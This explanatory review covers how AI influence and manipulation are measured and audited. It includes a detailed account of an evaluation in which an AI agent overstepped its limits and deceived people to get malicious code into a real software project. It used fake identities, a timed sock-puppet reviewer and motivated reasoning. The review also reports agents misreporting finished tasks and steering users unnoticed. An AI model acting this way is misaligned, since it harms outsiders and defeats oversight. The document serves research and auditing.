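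Other evidence on how long effects last is much weaker. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues reported in *When LLMs Manipulate* (October 2026) that manipulative wording still had an effect after a week, especially wording that appealed to authority. They recruited 120 people through mailing lists and online communities and gave each twelve tasks, some with manipulative answers and some with neutral ones. After a week, answers that appealed to authority scored 0.61 on their index of persistence, and neutral answers scored 0.32.

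These numbers are hard to interpret. The index comes from a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades, rather than directly from the share of people who still followed the advice. Answers with no manipulation still scored 0.32, which suggests that the index also measures something besides manipulation. And because every participant saw all the kinds of answer, a general loss or gain of trust a week later could have come from any of them. A better study would give each person only one kind of answer and report what they did a week later. Until someone runs one, the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is the better guide, and it suggests that most of the effect fades.

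### Warning people during the conversation

If people rarely notice a hidden goal, an interface could point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) tested this with 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice on matters such as managing their money. In every conversation, the agent secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the agent's third reply, the other half saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled suspect replies, and users could open a label to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

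Without warnings, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. They also trusted the agent less and thought its advice more biased, but their intention to follow the advice fell by less than their trust did. About 40 per cent of their messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the agent's motives.

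The 12-point difference is more reliable than the 78 per cent reduction. The researchers offered each participant topics on which they had given low ratings for belief and confidence. Some of those ratings will have been unusually low by chance, and such ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, whatever happens in between. If that accounted for 3 points of the rise in both groups, the agent's own effect would have been 12.3 points without warnings and 0.3 with them, a reduction of 98 per cent. The difference between the groups would still be 12 points, because random assignment spreads the chance rise evenly between them.

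The warned participants may also have reported less change because people dislike admitting that an agent they know to be manipulative has influenced them. Ending the experiment with a choice that required participants to give something up would have helped to check this.

Such warnings face two larger obstacles in a real product. The interface identified the agent's tactics by reading a plan that the agent wrote before each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The pump assistant's maker would therefore have to supply the plan, and if the maker planted the goal, it would have a strong reason to withhold it.

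The study also had no honest agent, so we can't tell whether the same labels would put people off good advice if shown by mistake. Since a text classifier would make many mistakes, a further experiment should put these labels on some honest conversations and count how often people reject advice they should have taken.

### Simulated users and small stakes

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated users, varying their expertise and stubbornness. The model instructed to use cues did so in 64.5 per cent of responses to simulated users, compared with 30.3 per cent in conversations with real people. For the model given only the goal, the rates were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent. The instructed model used cues more often in both settings, but both models' rates were more than twice as high with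 simulated users, probably because simulated users behave differently from real ones.

Simulated users are still useful for finding out when a model attempts manipulation, and for trying prompts too harmful to use on people, but they can't show that the attempts work. When a simulated buyer announces a new preference for Arden, a language model has only produced the text it predicts for a buyer in that position. The same is true of the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' study.

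Small stakes are harder to interpret because they could bias the results either way. People may give up a dollar on a whim but not their savings, in which case the experiments overstate a model's influence. Or they may be too uninterested in an invented supplement for a model to sway them, while someone in pain would listen closely, in which case the experiments understate it. Sabour and colleagues' participants risked nothing, because they were imagining themselves in someone else's position. For the pump assistant, a company could run the experiment on modest real orders, with the buyers' consent and a right to cancel.

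### The EU AI Act's threshold

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. A changed preference between two invented supplements falls far short of significant harm, and so does the loss of a dollar. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately use a lower threshold, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it, and because small harms may add up to a large one if they happen to enough people.

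An experiment can therefore provide only part of the evidence that a system breaches Article 5. Suppose a trial shows that the pump assistant raises Arden's share of orders from 50 to 60 per cent. Among 20,000 buyers, that is 2,000 changed orders. If the two suppliers' pumps are equally good and cost the same, hardly any of those buyers are worse off, although Bexley loses sales. If Arden's pumps often fail and the buyers run hospitals, the same shift could endanger patients. The trial would give the same result in both cases, so someone also has to find out what harm the changed decisions caused and whether the assistant used a prohibited technique.

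These experiments are least informative about the effect on vulnerable people. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which protected the participants but excluded some of the people a manipulative system could hurt most. Akbulut and colleagues left the personalised targeting of vulnerable people to future research. A regulator who used either study's average effect to judge whether significant harm was likely might underestimate the risk to vulnerable people.

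## Detecting influence in use and through third persons

Outside an experiment, there is usually no control group. Suppose all of a company's buyers have used the pump assistant for a year, and Arden's share of orders rose. The assistant may have caused the rise, but a price cut or a fire at Bexley's factory may have caused it instead.

The effect on any one person is also hard to see. Suppose the assistant raised Arden's share from 50 to 60 per cent without causing anyone to avoid Arden. Of every 60 buyers who ordered from Arden, 50 would have done so anyway. One of these 60 buyers can learn only that there is about a one in six chance that the assistant caused their order.

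A human decision also comes between the assistant and the order. The buyer can give reasons for choosing Arden and may sincerely believe them. If the finance director chose Arden after reading the assistant's summary, the director never used the assistant and may not know that it wrote the summary. The investigator has to trace the influence from the system's task to its output, then to the person's decision, and then to the result.

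### The attack on a software project

In July 2026, an AI agent left an unusually full record of such a chain while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

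That effort went as follows:

1. **Task.** The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.
2. **Agent.** It searched the internet and found a real open-source software project, which it wrongly took to be connected with the test. It decided to get malicious code into the project.
3. **Person.** A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, had to approve the code. The agent presented it as a bug fix, used false identities to press for approval, and sent the maintainer deceptive emails.
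4. **Intended result.** The maintainer would approve the code, and the agent would gain access to a machine that it thought it needed.

The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent sought approval as an instrumental goal, and when one way of getting it met resistance, it tried others. The maintainer had never used the system and had no reason to expect an AI agent, which is why influence through third persons is easy to miss.

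Someone else resisted first. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, who warned on the project's page that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and altered the code. It then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code independently. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would not look coordinated.

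Demir began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. In a Reuters interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, he said he had thought his opponent was human because it was lying to him. The agent had affected a person who was neither its user nor its original target, and a log of its actions could not have recorded his moment of doubt.

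### AISI's explanation, and how it found the activity

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had specifically told it to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

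Experts interpreted this differently. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to calling it "going rogue", since people had asked the system to hack and given it the means. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful. Mitchell's point explains the malicious code well but the invented reviewer less well, because the task did not require the agent to deceive bystanders.

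The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI discovered it because its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network used to disguise where traffic comes from. The evaluation team then found the malicious request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Automated scanning and expert reading of the transcripts found the remaining actions. The unusual traffic triggered the alert, not the attempt at influence, so an agent that pressed the maintainer over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

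### Whether the agent knew the people were real

AISI said at first that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly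 about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen, it still attacked in every run that the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the explicit prohibition evidently reduced attacks far more than evidence that someone would get hurt. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

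The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions under which it could carry on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument like this, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

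The maintainer in these follow-up runs was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason, and they think the problem was too rare in Mythos 5 to undermine the main result. Their suggestion that training favoured finishing tasks is tentative because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models.

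The question "did it know?" therefore has no single answer, because Mythos 5 could state the correct conclusion when asked and still act against it while working. An investigator who only interviewed the model would have predicted its behaviour badly.

### A paired test for biased advice

Anyone who read the agent's transcript could see that something was wrong, but biased advice may leave no such evidence. If two pumps are about equally good, an assistant can defensibly recommend either, and each conversation can be polite, accurate and well argued. The bias exists only in how often the assistant recommends one over the other.

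A paired test measures an assistant's bias toward a company by changing only which company benefits. The auditor asks the assistant to compare two quotes, one of them from a neutral firm called Calder. The other quote comes from Arden in the first version of the request and from Bexley in the second, with the same price, failure rate and delivery date. An unbiased assistant should recommend that quote equally often in both versions.

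Suppose it recommends the quote 62 per cent of the time when Arden would get the sale and 50 per cent when Bexley would. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce:

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\cdot 2/n}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average (0.56) and n is the number of answers per version. With 100 answers per version, the standard error is 0.070 and z is about 1.7. An unbiased assistant would produce a difference at least this large about 9 times in 100, so the result is suggestive at best. With 1,000 answers per version and the same difference in rates, the standard error is 0.022 and z is about 5.4. An unbiased assistant would produce a difference that large less than once in ten million tests.

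An auditor can learn almost nothing about bias from a single conversation. If a biased assistant recommends Arden's quote 62 per cent of the time and an unbiased one does so 50 per cent of the time, seeing one such recommendation multiplies the odds of bias by 0.62/0.50, or 1.24. An auditor who initially put the probability of bias at 50 per cent would raise it to 55 per cent. Reading the conversation more closely won't help if both assistants would have given the same reasons.

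The auditor can get stronger evidence from the same number of answers by comparing them in pairs. Suppose that in 16 of 100 pairs the assistant recommends the quote only under Arden's name, in 4 it does so only under Bexley's, and in the other 80 it gives the same answer under both. The difference is still 12 points, but the auditor now compares 16 with 4, and z is (16 − 4)/√20, or about 2.7. Smaller biases take far more answers to detect. Without pairing, the auditor would need nearly 10,000 answers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

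The auditor often won't know whom the assistant might favour. If the auditor tests twenty companies at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore repeat any positive test on fresh requests. The auditor can also run the test on a model trained to have a secret loyalty, to check that the test detects a known bias.

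A difference between the versions doesn't show what caused it. The assistant may associate Arden's name with something the request left out, such as a reputation for good repairs. The auditor can reduce this problem by stating the relevant facts for both firms, but any remaining difference may still reflect a habit rather than a goal. To study the finance director's position, the auditor can ask the assistant to summarize each version and have people choose a supplier from the summary alone, without telling them what is being tested. This detects a slant even when the assistant doesn't explicitly recommend a supplier.

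### Testing whether a model can steer someone unnoticed

A biased assistant is more dangerous if the people it steers don't notice. Anthropic tested whether models could steer people unnoticed in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton, Wagner and colleagues, 2024). Participants made a fictional business decision after reading documents with the help of an AI assistant, which was secretly trying to lead them to the wrong choice. The researchers recorded what participants chose and how suspicious they were. A more aggressive assistant steered more people to the wrong choice but also aroused more suspicion. The researchers concluded that simple precautions were enough for the Claude models of the time and that stronger ones would probably be necessary soon.

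A test needs to measure both wrong decisions and suspicion. Counting only wrong decisions gives a high score to a clumsy manipulator whom any real user would stop trusting, while an assistant with no influence at all scores well if the test counts only suspicion. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, for example, the catalogue of tactics made the agent easier to notice but did not lead to more harmful choices.

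Newer tests give the model a long task and measure whether it tries to influence someone without being told to. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with outsiders who were not legitimate targets, and recorded how far each model went. The stages included creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver the code.

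| Developer | Model | Runs with a delivery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These rates measure only propensity, because the reviewers were simulated.

The low figures also offer limited reassurance. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles for stopping, so it might go further where the attack was easier. The more recent Anthropic models mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, but they identified the situation as an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent figure hard to apply to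 real tasks.

### Influence in real conversations

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of staged tests, though they bring others. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that relying on the AI leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or taking actions that don't fit their values. The severe cases were rare:

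| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Even the rarest of these would account for about 250 conversations in the sample. Rates were higher in personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores to find them would be misled.

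Here, "potential" means that the classifier judged whether a conversation could have such an effect. A transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards and never shows what they would have done without Claude. For example, someone who asks Claude for a message to send to a partner may send it, rewrite it or decide not to send it.

Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,600 harmless conversations, about half of its flags would be mistakes at a flagged rate of 1 in 1,300. The researchers checked their classifier against human judgements, but human reviewers can also disagree about whether an answer replaced a person's judgement or merely informed it.

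Disempowerment is not evidence of a hidden goal either. In many of the conversations, users asked Claude to decide for them and accepted the answer with little resistance. A model could produce this pattern because it aims to make users dependent, because training has made it too agreeable, or because it simply answers what it is asked. An assistant with a hidden goal, such as selling Arden's pumps, might hardly appear in these figures, because choosing a slightly worse pump is not a severe loss of control over one's life.

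### Scanning, holdout groups and reports

Companies have three main ways to look for influence while a system is in use. They can scan transcripts with software or human readers, keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't get the suspected feature, or collect reports from the people affected.

| Method | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript scanning | Open attempts, such as threats, false identities and false claims | A slant that looks reasonable in each conversation; what people did next |
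| Holdout group | An average change in decisions, even if nobody noticed it | Harm to a few people; the reason for the change |
| Reports | Effects on outsiders and events after the conversation | Influence that felt like the person's own judgement |

Scanning works best when reviewers know what they are looking for. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. But a scanner can go wrong if it accepts an agent's own account. If Mythos 5 writes that a maintainer is simulated, a scanner that reads this reasoning may mistake the attack for a legitimate part of the test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with their own email accounts and files, and found that they sometimes reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. Reviewers should therefore compare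 what an agent wrote with what it did.

A holdout group provides the missing comparison. The pump company could show a random tenth of its buyers a plain table of quotes without a recommendation, then compare their orders with everyone else's. Randomising by company would be better than by buyer, because a finance director who reads summaries for buyers in both groups would make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

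An average can hide an effect on a small group. Suppose the assistant exploits only the most nervous 2 per cent of buyers, and raises Arden's share among them from 50 to 100 per cent. Arden's overall share rises by only one percentage point, and the company would need about 39,000 buyers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. It would need far fewer if it compared only nervous buyers, but it would have to think of doing so and be able to identify them. A holdout group would not have helped detect the July attack, which depended on one maintainer's decision.

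Reports have the opposite strengths. Demir warned the maintainer before AISI had stopped the agent, and he didn't need access to any transcript to do so. But he could report the attempt only because he had examined the code instead of accepting the second account's reassurance. A company could make reports more useful by telling outsiders when an AI system wrote what they are reading and giving them somewhere to complain. It should also ask a random sample of them about their decisions, because people who complain are mostly those who noticed something.

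### Who people think caused the outcome

People's decisions to report or investigate a system also depend on whom they hold responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people in the UK and the US read stories in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. In some stories the human gave the instruction and the AI carried it out, and in others the roles were reversed. Readers rated how much each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

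| Instruction | Who did the hacking | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking banks | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Make money | AI | 51 | 80 |
| Make money by hacking banks | Human | 84 | 56 |
| Make money | Human | 93 | 27 |

When the instruction specified the crime, readers held the human more responsible, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction was innocent, they blamed whichever party chose to commit the crime, but held a human who made that choice more responsible than an AI that did. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous and therefore less able to depart from its instructions.

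If investigators share this tendency, they may stop too early when influence passes through a person. For example, they may look no further than the buyer who signed an order, because nobody forced the choice and the assistant only gave advice. But readers in the study also assigned more responsibility to whichever party intended the harm, so they might judge the assistant more harshly if they learned that it had a hidden goal. This is an extrapolation, since none of the stories involved an AI secretly steering a human. Each story also stated what both parties had done, whereas investigators of a real case have to discover those facts.

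In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Readers rated the developer as a major cause, which lowered their ratings of the human user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. The July incident also had more than two parties. Anthropic trained the model, AISI gave it internet access without watching it in real time, and the agent chose the maintainer as its target.

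An investigator should separate cause from blame. Whether an order would have gone to Bexley without the assistant is a factual question, which a holdout group can answer on average. How to divide blame among the buyer, the developer and whoever wrote the system prompt depends on what each knew and could have prevented, which the order figures don't show.
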